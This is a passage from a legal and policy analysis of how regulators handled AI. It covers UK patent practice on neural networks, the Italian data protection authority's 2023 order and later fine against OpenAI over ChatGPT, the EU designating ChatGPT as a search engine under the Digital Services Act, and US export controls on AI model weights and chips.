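The Office had little choice but to follow the High Court, whose rulings bind it. But its first change of practice lasted less than eight months. A company that filed in January 2024 might have based its application on the idea that a neural network was not a program. By August 2024 it would have faced the objection it had expected to avoid, and by February 2026 the test behind that objection no longer applied.

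Some of these losses are hard to undo. An applicant can't add new technical information to a British application after filing it, and normally has four and a half years to make it meet the legal requirements. The Office publishes most applications after 18 months. If a company abandoned its application after publication, the published application would usually prevent it from patenting the same invention later. Nobody seems to have counted how many applicants abandoned or narrowed their claims between 2023 and 2026, so the total loss is unknown.

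The effects extend beyond AI. Lewis Silkin's *Charting a new course for computer implemented inventions* (2026) describes an application for a display that enlarges the relevant part of a gauge when a reading crosses a threshold. The examiner had objected under the *Aerotel* test that this was a computer program and a presentation of information, but the Supreme Court removed the test during the application process. Marks & Clerk's *Rewriting the rules* explains that examiners must reconsider such objections under the new notice. An applicant who had continued with the application was therefore better off than one who had accepted the objection.

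Applicants who took the cheaper national route were exposed to each change in the UK Intellectual Property Office's practice. Companies with more money could partly avoid this by applying to the European Patent Office, which can grant patents that take effect in the United Kingdom and used its own approach throughout. Until 2026, though, a British court could have applied *Aerotel* and revoked such a patent.

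The Office could have reduced the harm by keeping affected applications open while the appeals continued and warning applicants not to drop claims that a higher court might restore. That would have left competitors unsure for longer about what they were free to copy, but it would still have been less harmful than inviting companies to rely on a ruling the Office itself was trying to overturn.

Emotional Perception still has no patent. Its application went back to the Office, where the examiner assessed inventiveness twice, once disregarding the non-technical features before looking at earlier technology and once disregarding them afterwards. CMS's *UK patent practice note about search and examination* reports that both assessments reached the same conclusion and that the Office was about to set a hearing date. Marks & Clerk's analysts think the courts may yet have to decide which order is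 right and what "technical" means.

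## Italy's data protection authority and ChatGPT, 2023 to 2026

Unlike the British patent office, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted before any court had ruled. In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Garante ordered the company to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI changed its product within weeks. The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million, but a court annulled the fine in March 2026 without deciding whether the company had broken the law.

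### Four disputed questions

The relevant law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied across the European Union since 2018. It covers personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. Anyone who processes such data needs one of six legal bases, which include the person's consent, a contract with that person, and the "legitimate interest" of the company or someone else.

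Training a language model is hard to fit into this list. OpenAI told the Garante that more than 99% of its pre-training data came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a vast collection of web pages. The company has no contract with most of the people those pages mention and no practical way to ask for their consent, so it relies on legitimate interest. To do so, a company must need the data for its purpose, and people's rights must not outweigh its interest. In 2023 no court had decided whether collecting text from much of the web can meet that test.

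The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, and companies must take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. A language model generates probable text, so it can produce a false biography of a real person. OpenAI argued that it had warned users not to treat ChatGPT as an accurate source, but such a warning helps the user more than the person described.

Another dispute is over whether a trained model contains personal data. If it does, people might be able to demand that a company erase their data from it, and anyone who runs a copy takes on duties under the GDPR. OpenAI told the Garante that its model consisted of strings of numbers and code, and that text converted into tokens for training should count as "dematerialised". Hamburg's data protection authority took a similar view of language models in a 2024 discussion paper.

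The last question was which national authority could decide the other questions. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company that processes data across several member states answers mainly to one lead authority, in the country of its main or only EU establishment. A company with no EU establishment answers to each national authority separately. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, but it was about to set one up in Ireland.

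### The order and the changes it brought

On 20 March 2023 a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers, potentially including 440 in Italy. The Garante opened an inquiry that went well beyond the bug. On 30 March its president issued an emergency order against OpenAI, citing inaccurate output and the lack of a proper privacy notice, a legal basis for training and age checks. In response, OpenAI blocked access from Italy, where ChatGPT had about 1.8 million monthly users.

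On 11 April the Garante suspended the order on nine conditions. One required OpenAI to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and to rely instead on consent or legitimate interest. The Garante thus ruled out contract, the weakest of the three options, without deciding whether either of the others was valid. OpenAI chose legitimate interest and restored the service on 28 April.

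The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that later imposed the fine, records what OpenAI had changed by then.

- It published an explanation of how it used personal data in training, which also covered people who had never used ChatGPT.
- It gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data or asking for its deletion.
- It let users keep their conversations out of training through a form.
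- It asked new users for their date of birth and refused those under 13. Users aged 13 to 17 had to confirm that a parent had agreed.

The age check in April relied on whatever birth date the user typed. OpenAI did not choose an outside company, Yoti, to verify ages until September. Yoti's methods included checking identity documents and estimating age from a selfie. Accuracy proved harder to address, and OpenAI said it would correct false statements about people where it could and otherwise stop ChatGPT from giving out information about them.

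Some of this might have happened anyway. OpenAI had drafted an assessment of its legal basis in February and had already offered users a way to opt out of training. But it admitted that people who did not use ChatGPT had no way to opt out until the Garante intervened. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) is sceptical about the later fine but credits the order with concrete changes to a product that hundreds of millions of people used.

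### What four weeks without ChatGPT cost

The block began suddenly and affected only one country, so economists could use it as a natural experiment. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), studied more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared changes in users' hourly output in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered.

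The recovery was probably due in part to people getting around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky also used a weighted average of other countries to estimate what Italians would have done without it. Compared with that estimate, Google searches for tools that bypass internet restrictions rose in Italy, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. The block may therefore have disrupted programmers' work for a few days rather than reduced their output for a month. It also protected Italians less than it appeared to, since people who reached ChatGPT through Tor were still handing over their conversations.

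*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), by the same economists, covered more than 36,000 GitHub users and found more mixed results. For a short time after the block, less experienced Italian programmers produced more and better code, while experienced ones did less well on routine tasks. Public GitHub activity is only part of a programmer's work, and neither paper can show how a permanent block would affect people who had come to depend on far better models.

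In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), Jeremy Bertomeu and three co-authors compared Italian companies whose work was more exposed to generative AI with companies that were less exposed. During the block, the more exposed group's shares returned about 9% less, and the gap was largest among smaller and younger companies. Bertomeu and his co-authors also found signs that investors had more trouble processing information, including fewer forecasts from analysts in Italy.

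A 9% difference is too large to represent the value of one month's access to a chatbot. Investors may have feared a longer ban or stricter Italian regulation of AI in general, and those fears would largely have been mistaken. Other news affecting technology-heavy companies that month could also explain some of the gap. The result is better evidence that an abrupt order alarms investors than of how much output Italy lost.

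### A fine that left the hardest questions to Ireland

The Garante took until 26 January 2024 to bring formal charges. It signed its final decision, No. 755, on 2 November and announced it on 20 December. The fine was about 1.58% of OpenAI's worldwide revenue for 2023.

| What the Garante found | Fine |
|---|---|
| No legal basis identified before launch, poor privacy notices and no age checks, treated as linked breaches | €9,000,000 |
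| Failure to run the required publicity campaign properly | €5,680,000 |
| Failure to report the March 2023 data breach to the Garante | €320,000 |

More than a third of the fine therefore concerned a publicity campaign. One of the nine conditions required OpenAI to agree a message with the Garante and use the press, radio, television and the internet to tell Italians that it had probably collected their data. OpenAI placed notices in two newspapers and arranged an interview with its chief technology officer, but did not agree the content with the Garante first. Decision No. 755 also ordered a new six-month campaign.

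OpenAI had reported the data breach to the Irish authority within the 72-hour deadline, expecting that authority to pass the information on. The Garante replied that OpenAI's Irish subsidiary did not yet exist, so the company should have notified the authority in each country whose users the bug affected.

On the legal basis for processing personal data, the Garante found only that OpenAI had failed to show it had chosen one in time. OpenAI argued that it had released ChatGPT as a research preview, and that the GDPR began to apply only once Europeans discovered it and used it as a service. The Garante answered that the law applied from the launch on 30 November 2022, because OpenAI had deliberately offered the service worldwide. OpenAI's first draft assessment of its legitimate interest dated from 24 February 2023, almost three months after the launch.

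The Garante did not decide whether legitimate interest could justify the training. It sent that question and the accuracy charge to the Irish authority because it regarded both as ongoing matters. It made no finding on whether the model contained personal data. Even if the fine had stood, companies would have learned that they must document a legal basis before launch, but not whether legitimate interest, the usual basis, is valid.

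The size of the fine was also open to criticism. The Garante took OpenAI's cooperation into account, according to its *ChatGPT, the Italian data protection authority closes the preliminary investigation* (2024). Yet the Cross-Border Data Forum article points out that the fine was close to the €20 million penalty for Clearview AI, a company known for mass biometric surveillance. The article accepts that OpenAI had clearly neglected basic requirements when it launched ChatGPT in Europe.

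### Why the court annulled it

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. In March 2025 the Tribunale di Roma, the city's court of first instance, suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million. The publicity campaign was suspended automatically. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision on the first ground alone, that the Garante was no longer the competent authority (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

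1. ChatGPT involved cross-border processing, so a lead authority would normally take any decision to punish OpenAI.
2. The GDPR does not say what happens if a company sets up in the EU while a national case is pending. The court therefore turned to a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities. It accepted that the opinion was not binding but treated it as an authoritative guide.
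3. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already adopted a final decision.
4. The Garante had opened its case lawfully in January 2024. On 15 February the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's subsidiary as its EU establishment, so the Garante should have transferred the case immediately. It issued its decision almost nine months later.
5. None of the exceptions applied. These cover cases that affect only one country, urgent provisional measures, and cases that the lead authority declines to take.

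The Garante's main defence was that a case moves to another authority only if the infringement is continuing. In its view, OpenAI had completed its failures before February 2024, while the Garante was still competent, and opening an office in Dublin could not undo them. It relied on a passage in the EDPB's opinion stating that such questions concern "mainly" continuing infringements. The judge replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". She also objected that, under this rule, an authority would have to decide what kind of infringement had occurred before knowing whether it had the power to decide the case. One company's conduct could then be divided between two authorities, as had happened here.

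The Garante also argued that the law in force when an infringement occurs should govern it. The judge answered that the law had not changed. The relevant change was one of fact, because OpenAI now had an establishment in Ireland. Other national authorities had responded by sending their files on the company to Dublin.

The ruling gives companies and regulators a clear cut-off date, which is an advantage over the Garante's test. But it lets a company under investigation change its regulator before a decision. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, notes that OpenAI incorporated its Irish subsidiary four days after the data breach, though the court made no finding about its motives. OpenAI said it had been working on the Irish office before the bug appeared, and many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland.

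The Garante could have avoided the problem by moving faster. It had more than ten months between the emergency order and the Irish recognition, but brought charges only 20 days before the case passed to the Irish regulator. Its experience supports Cortez's advice to follow up a tentative first step quickly.

The judgment did not affect the 2023 orders, and OpenAI had already made the changes they required. OpenAI never had to pay the fine, and the court made each side pay its own legal costs. The law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the original allegations (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026). But the Irish authority has a reputation for slow enforcement. In January 2025, the EU's General Court rejected its objections to further investigating a complaint about Meta from May 2018, according to PPC Land.

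In March the Garante said it could not decide whether to appeal until it had seen the court's reasons, which became public on 28 May. On 17 June, ADVANT Nctm reported no appeal and described the Italian chapter as closed "for now". In such cases, Italian law allows an appeal only to the Court of Cassation, and only on points of law. The Rome judge could have asked the EU's Court of Justice to interpret the one-stop-shop rule, but a court of first instance has no duty to do so. Three years after the emergency order, the case had produced no appellate ruling on any of the four questions.

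Cross-Border Data Forum reports that by March 2026, decision No. 755 was the only final GDPR decision in Europe on ChatGPT's launch period, although authorities in Spain, France, Germany and Poland had opened investigations.

### Guidance from all the authorities together

While national cases stalled, the authorities tried to agree on common answers. In September 2024 the Irish authority asked the EDPB about AI models, noting that national regulators had no harmonised position. The EDPB issued its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) on 17 December, three days before the Garante announced its fine.

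The EDPB rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. A model built to imitate one person's voice, for example, would not be. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even though nobody could read it there directly. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that somebody could extract training data about a person is insignificant, and so is the likelihood that ordinary queries would produce such data, even by accident. In assessing both, regulators must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

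The EDPB confirmed that legitimate interest can be the legal basis for both training and using an AI model. The company has to identify a lawful, specific and real interest, show that no less intrusive method would serve it, and weigh it against the rights of the people concerned. Much depends on what those people could reasonably expect, which may differ between someone who posts on a public forum and someone who doesn't know their details are online at all.

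The EDPB also considered what happens if, for example, a hospital uses a model that a developer trained unlawfully. If the model still contains personal data, regulators should ask whether the hospital appropriately checked how the developer had trained it. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the original breach should not affect the hospital's use.

These answers narrow the dispute but leave most of it to be decided case by case. Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues write in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* that organisations welcomed the confirmation of legitimate interest but had hoped for practical solutions, and were only "partway there". The Irish authority had not asked about accuracy, which an EDPB task force had addressed in May 2024. The task force concluded that warnings to users are important but don't excuse a company from the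 accuracy rule.

The EDPB also left out sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, which may be the most serious difficulty for web scraping. The GDPR generally forbids processing such data unless one of several exceptions applies, and legitimate interest is not among them. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that if a company collects a mixed set of data in bulk and can't separate the items at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. Applied strictly, that ruling could make much large-scale scraping unlawful, however strong the company's interest.

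Courts have since made some progress on the other points. In May 2025 the higher regional court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts, accepting that legitimate interest could justify the training, but it ruled only in interim proceedings. In September 2025 the Court of Justice held, in a case unrelated to AI, that coded data may be personal for one holder and not for another, depending on whether each can realistically identify the person. A company that runs someone else's model might use that reasoning to argue that the model contains no data that is personal for that company.

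The Irish authority has changed companies' behaviour without waiting for such rulings. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause its training plans, and Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, easier ways to object and more technical safeguards. In August 2024 it took X to the Irish High Court for using public posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. These interventions resemble the Garante's 2023 order more than its fine, because they secured changes quickly but set no precedent for other companies.

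In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state that AI training can be a legitimate interest. The wider legislative package was still unsettled when ADVANT Nctm wrote in June 2026. If the amendment passes, it would largely settle the question of legal basis that the Garante raised in 2023 and later referred to the Irish data protection authority. Companies would still have to balance their interest against people's rights, and the amendment would not determine how accurate a chatbot must be about a real person.

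## The European Commission and ChatGPT as a search engine

The European Commission had to decide how another law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), applies to ChatGPT. Italy's data protection authority had acted four months after the chatbot's launch, while the Commission took ten months to decide after OpenAI reported enough users to qualify. Most published legal commentary supported the Commission's interpretation, but it's still unclear how much of ChatGPT the decision covers.

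### Applying the definition

Article 3(j) defines a search engine by four elements: it is an intermediary service, it searches in principle all websites, it accepts queries on any subject, and it returns results in any format.

A prompt is clearly a query. The element about websites is nearly as easy to meet when ChatGPT searches the web. Publishers can keep their pages out of its results, but the words "in principle" allow for such gaps. Lorente and Gardhouse point out that even Google indexes only about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages.

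It is harder to establish that ChatGPT is an "intermediary service". The DSA recognises three kinds: services that transmit information, services that cache it temporarily, and hosting services that store what users provide. It doesn't assign search engines to any of them. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that search engines and ChatGPT are both hosts because they store users' queries. Hacker and colleagues had objected in 2023 that a language model can't be a host because the model, not the user, produces the text. This is a good argument against treating ChatGPT's answers as hosted content, but a weaker one against classing ChatGPT as a search engine, because the DSA classes search engines as intermediaries even though website owners don't ask Google to store their pages.

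The distinction also matters for the liability shield, which platforms get because other people supply their content. Stan notes that extending the shield to a chatbot would imply that someone else supplied the model's answers.

### Are composed answers "results"?

A conventional search engine finds and links to pages that other people wrote, whereas ChatGPT writes new text. On a narrow reading, that text is an answer and not a "result". Article 3(q), which defines a search engine's active users, gives this reading some support. It counts people who submit a query and see information that the service has indexed and presented, but a paragraph that ChatGPT has just written is not in any index.

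There are good replies to the narrow reading when ChatGPT searches the web. The definition covers results "in any format", ChatGPT links to the sites it used, and its outside search providers keep indexes. Google and Bing now put AI summaries in their results, so the narrow reading would exclude part of what Google shows its users. Recital 119, an explanatory passage in the EU's AI Act, also discusses chatbots that search the web and combine the results with their existing knowledge into a single output. It says they may be used to provide online search engines. A recital in a later law can't amend the DSA, but it is strong evidence of how legislators understood the term.

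The case is much weaker when ChatGPT answers from its training alone, because Article 3(j) requires a search of websites and the model then searches none. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that the model's parameters work somewhat like an index and meet the same need. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) also favours a functional reading, and notes that the Commission took a "functional approach" to another DSA term when it fined X in December 2025. But if meeting the same need were enough, a digital encyclopaedia compiled from web pages would be a search engine too.

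### One service or two

The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) explains in two sentences that ChatGPT responds to prompts, "including by searching the web", and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. Three days after the announcement, Tobias Mast of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research noted that the Commission had not yet published the decision itself. In Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026), Mast calls the classification reasonable but warns that some provisions fit chatbots imperfectly because legislators designed them for services that distribute other people's content.

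Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* had earlier reported a simpler explanation from an unnamed Commission source, who said ChatGPT is like a search engine because it can direct people to websites. The source added that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, such as Grok.

In its announcement, the Commission designates ChatGPT by name but doesn't say whether the designation covers conversations in which ChatGPT never searches the web. Stan, citing Politico, describes a narrow reading under which the DSA should apply when a user asks who is standing in a local election, but may not when the user discusses whom to vote for. MLex, a regulatory news service, reports that a cross-party group of EU lawmakers asked the Commission whether search and conversation were one service or two, and whether treating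 them separately would leave gaps.

Vermeulen and Lemoine see no sign that the decision separates the two functions. They compare it to the designation of Snapchat, which the Commission based on the app's social network rather than its private messaging. But a designated company must also assess risks from "related systems", and they think the chat function may be one.

That argument seems stronger for ChatGPT than for Snapchat. Messaging is a distinct part of Snapchat, whereas ChatGPT can switch search on and off automatically within a single conversation. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that it uses search for 46% of queries. OpenAI would struggle to assess the risks of ChatGPT's search answers without examining the model that writes them. It is less certain that the company must also assess harms that arise only in conversation, such as ChatGPT reinforcing a vulnerable user's delusions.

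### The timetable and the duties

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function had averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to 30 September, above the 45 million threshold for designation. The Commission said it was assessing the matter, and officials told Politico that a decision might not come until mid-2026, according to Inside Telecom's *Europe's Digital Dilemma and the Long Road to Regulating ChatGPT*. OpenAI's reported figure had risen to 159.1 million by the time the Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026.

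The new duties do not yet apply, because the Commission's announcement allows four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". Press reports give different start dates. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gives the end of November, and PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives the end of December.

Besides the regular risk assessments, audits and data access, OpenAI will have to assess risks before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. MLex reports that this could slow the company's model updates in Europe. ChatGPT began showing advertisements in Europe in August 2026, so OpenAI will also need a public register of who paid for each ad, whom it targeted and how many people it reached.

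OpenAI does not appear to have challenged the designation. A company normally has two months and ten days after notification to ask the General Court to annul a decision, so OpenAI's deadline was probably around 10 November. A case filed just before then might not be public yet. A company that misses the deadline generally can't dispute its designation later, though OpenAI could still argue about the scope of its duties if the Commission tried to fine it.

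OpenAI had reasons not to sue. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, it has treated ChatGPT as subject to the DSA's general duties for search engines in its transparency reports since 2024. The search engine label may also help OpenAI under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large technology companies. Search Engine Journal reports that a July 2026 decision under that law lets chatbots with search functions obtain Google's search data if they meet its definition of a search engine. But Vermeulen and Lemoine think the DSA designation makes it more plausible that OpenAI will eventually face obligations under the Digital Markets Act.

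### Zalando and Amazon

Two earlier cases suggest what would have happened if OpenAI had sued. The Commission designated the shopping sites Zalando and Amazon Store as very large online platforms on 25 April 2023, and both companies challenged the decisions in the General Court.

| Company | General Court judgment | Time since designation | Result | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zalando | 3 September 2025 | 28 months | Challenge dismissed | Said it would appeal |
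| Amazon | 19 November 2025 | Almost 31 months | Challenge dismissed | Said it intended to appeal |

Zalando's case is the closer parallel because Zalando is also a hybrid. It sells its own stock and lets other merchants sell on the same site, and the DSA's platform rules cover only the second service. Zalando argued that only about 30 million people counted as users of that service. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Zalando v Commission* (2025), the General Court let the Commission count all 83 million visitors because Zalando couldn't show which of them had seen other merchants' listings. MLex's *Zalando to challenge EU court ruling upholding VLOP status under DSA* (2025) reports that the company complained that the ruling left the counting method uncertain.

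So a service can qualify even if only part of it fits the definition, and a company that can't separate that part's users from the rest may have to count them all. OpenAI would have gained little from disputing the count, since its figure covers only search users and is still three and a half times the threshold.

Amazon challenged the law itself, arguing that the extra duties violated its fundamental rights. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Amazon EU v Commission* (2025), the General Court accepted that the duties could be expensive and technically complex, and that they interfered with Amazon's freedom to run its business. But it held that the risks very large platforms pose to society justified the interference. Amazon was "disappointed", according to AFP's *EU court confirms Amazon subject to bloc's digital rules* (2025).

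Both companies had to comply while they waited. The General Court of the European Union explained in *Amazon Services Europe v Commission* (2023) that courts presume EU decisions are lawful, so a lawsuit doesn't suspend them. A judge can order a suspension only in exceptional cases. The company must show that it has a serious legal argument and would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and the judge may also weigh the company's interests against the public's.

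Amazon asked the court to suspend two duties. The first was to offer customers recommendations that don't rely on profiling them. The court's president refused to suspend this duty, because customers might not choose that option and Amazon could explain its drawbacks to them. The second was to publish a register of advertisements. In September 2023 the president suspended that duty, accepting that publication would probably cause Amazon irreparable harm, but still required Amazon to compile the register.

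The Commission appealed, and in *Commission v Amazon Services Europe* (2024), the vice-president of the Court of Justice of the European Union ended the suspension on 27 March. He agreed that Amazon had a serious argument and would probably suffer irreparable harm, since its advertisers' strategies could not be made secret again once published. But advertising brought in only 7% of Amazon's revenue, and if Amazon won later, it could still stop publishing new information. A suspension could delay achieving the law's aims for years and would give Amazon an advantage over other designated platforms. By then, Amazon had kept its register private for about seven months after the duty to publish it would otherwise have begun.

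The Sixth Circuit, by contrast, had stayed the FCC's broadband order without weighing compliance costs against the rule's benefits, because it thought the rule unlawful. The Luxembourg judge had not found Amazon likely to win, which explains part of the difference. Still, the Commission can usually expect a designation to remain in force for more than two years before the General Court rules, which makes the benefits before a ruling (A·N in the model of acting and waiting) relatively secure.

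The cost of undoing the designation is harder to estimate. Verfassungsblog cites estimates for one large platform that range from $150 million (an industry group's research centre) to €260 million a year (the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation). If a court annulled the designation, OpenAI would lose what it had spent on audits and reports but probably wouldn't have to rebuild ChatGPT.

### What the ten months bought

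The Commission made its first 19 designations in April 2023, just over two months after the deadline for companies to publish their user numbers. At that pace, it would have designated ChatGPT around the start of 2026, and the extra duties would have begun around May. The slower decision delayed these duties by about eight months.

During that time OpenAI didn't have to produce the DSA's risk assessment, undergo its audits or give approved researchers access to its data. The Commission also lacked the direct supervisory powers over ChatGPT that it had over designated services. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into Grok, which it could do because X had been designated. ChatGPT had more than enough users to be designated, but it was subject only to the DSA's general duties.

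It is hard to know how much harm this caused. Digital Watch's *AI chatbots raise risks as EU urged to enforce DSA rules* describes a Finnish teenager who planned a violent attack after using a chatbot, and tests in which eight of ten chatbots produced harmful information or encouraged violence. These are good reasons for supervision, but they don't show that an earlier designation would have prevented anything, especially if the DSA doesn't fully cover conversation. Enforcement is also slow. The Commission fined the shopping platform Temu in May 2026, almost two years after designating it. The ad register would have recorded little before August, when the advertisements began. The main loss was probably information, because the first risk assessment, the first audit and outside researchers' first look at the data will all come later.

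The benefits of the delay are even harder to see. The first user figure was already 2.7 times the threshold, and the Commission had been treating ChatGPT as a search engine for the general duties since 2024. The full decision may contain a careful analysis that would help in court. Politics may also have contributed to the delay. Verfassungsblog describes American threats of trade action and visa bans on Europeans involved in technology regulation, but no direct evidence shows that these affected the timing.

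The Commission wasn't waiting for a court either. As of February 2026, no court had applied Article 3(j) to generative AI, and a designation was the most obvious way to get a ruling. The Commission could have designated ChatGPT for its search function early in the year and taken longer to decide whether the DSA covers the rest of the service, a question it left open in its announcement anyway.

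## US export controls and access to AI models

OpenAI could have challenged its designation in a court in Luxembourg. A company that disputes an American export control is much less likely to get a hearing, because Congress exempted these controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a worldwide rule on AI models and chips, suspended it by press release, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models, and restricted renting chips to Chinese companies. None of these actions appears to have led to a court ruling on what counts as an "export".

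### What counts as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorises the president to control exports, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers most of those controls. BIS keeps a list of controlled items and decides who needs a licence to send them where. Its powers depend on a few defined terms.

- An export is the shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States in any manner. Sending the item on to another foreign country is a reexport.
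- An in-country transfer is a change in who uses an item, or what they use it for, within one foreign country.
- Technology is information that someone needs to develop, produce or use an item.
- A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. The law treats it as an export to that person's home country, though permanent residents generally don't count as foreigners.

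BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by writing to it. These "is-informed" letters take effect immediately, and BIS doesn't publish them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) traces the authority for them to a power over activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. BIS has used the letters fairly regularly against sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before announcing broader restrictions.

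How well these terms fit AI depends on what the foreign user receives.

| What a user abroad receives | What crosses the border | Fit with "export" |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of a model's weights | The weights | Close |
| Answers from a model on an American server | Only the answers | Poor, unless an answer is itself controlled technology |
| Computing time on chips in the United States | Data and results | Poor |
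| Computing time on chips in a third country | The chips, but only as far as the third country | Close for shipping the chips, poor for renting them out |

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's involvement, so sending weights abroad is much like shipping a machine. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights the cleanest fit for export controls.

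The legal premise that remote use is also an export is contested. A customer who sends questions to a model over the internet never receives the weights, and BIS's earlier opinions count against controlling such use. In January 2009 it advised that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also took the view that foreigners could use software on American servers without an export taking place, as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

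Congress passed ECRA nine years after the first of these opinions. A judge might infer that Congress accepted BIS's view of "export", as the D.C. Circuit inferred that Congress had accepted the Copyright Office's view of authorship. The inference is weaker here, since few legislators are likely to have read BIS's advisory opinions. But if BIS reversed the opinions, it could no longer claim that its reading had been consistent.

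Rozenshtein describes another theory, under which some of a model's answers are exports. If a chatbot tells someone abroad how to build a hacking tool that is on the control list, its explanation could count as "technology" under the regulations. This theory may work for particular answers, but most don't involve controlled items, and the regulations generally exempt information that is already public. To block all foreign use on this theory, the government would have to argue that the company can't reliably filter out the dangerous answers.

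### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule avoided these difficulties by controlling the weights and chips themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security published it as an interim final rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), on 15 January 2025, five days before the change of president. The rule required a licence to send any country advanced chips or the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose developers have not published the weights). Officials would consider the destination, the amount of computing power or the model's performance, and the recipient's security.

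BIS wanted a worldwide requirement because Chinese companies had been buying chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. It chose to control weights because others can often find or reconstruct a model's design, but training new weights for a leading model takes a huge cluster of chips.

The rule took legal effect on 13 January, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May, which was also the deadline for comments. BIS said the delay would give companies time to study the rule and respond before it applied, so the rule worked a little like an ordinary proposal, despite its form. The delay also kept the rule easy to undo, as the FDA's phase-in did for its rule on laboratory tests.

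### Suspension by press release

On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, Commerce announced in a press release that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It promised to rescind the rule formally and replace it. Until it did, the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations.

That November, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the press release was a rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and Commerce had not sent the press release. After an agency submits a rule, Congress has 60 days in which it can use special procedures to disapprove it.

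In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026), GAO found that the planned rescission was not yet ready for review because Commerce had taken none of the necessary steps. But it found that the decision not to enforce was a rule, because it applied to every company, had future effect and changed policy.

Commerce argued that it had only told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion, and that this was not final agency action under the courts' test. GAO replied that this test determines when a private party can sue, not what Congress may review. GAO also did not consider the instruction to staff provisional, since Commerce had issued no draft and asked for no comments. In practice, the press release had suspended licensing and reporting duties for a whole industry. Commerce had predicted a "significant positive impact on the marketplace", which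 made it hard to present the policy as an internal matter.

Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on 18 May. The decision had little direct effect, because GAO can't make BIS enforce anything. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) thought it added to the confusion about which controls applied. Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the Diffusion Rule, which was still legally in force. The government has five years to bring a case under ECRA. A company that had relied on the press release would have a reasonable defence, but couldn't be certain that a later administration would accept it.

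The suspension also made it unclear whether older controls that the Diffusion Rule had rewritten still applied. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the office receiving them was outside China. On 31 May 2026, more than a year after the press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) to clarify that exporters still needed this licence.

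BIS could have avoided much of this by publishing a formal stay of the Diffusion Rule, because exporters would have known which law applied. It did this in November 2025 for a different interim final rule, on affiliates of companies under export restrictions, which it suspended for one year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended that stay.

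The Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, 18 months after the press release, when a new interim final rule rescinded most of it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule also removed the special category for model weights. That category was the BIS control on models that best fitted the word "export".

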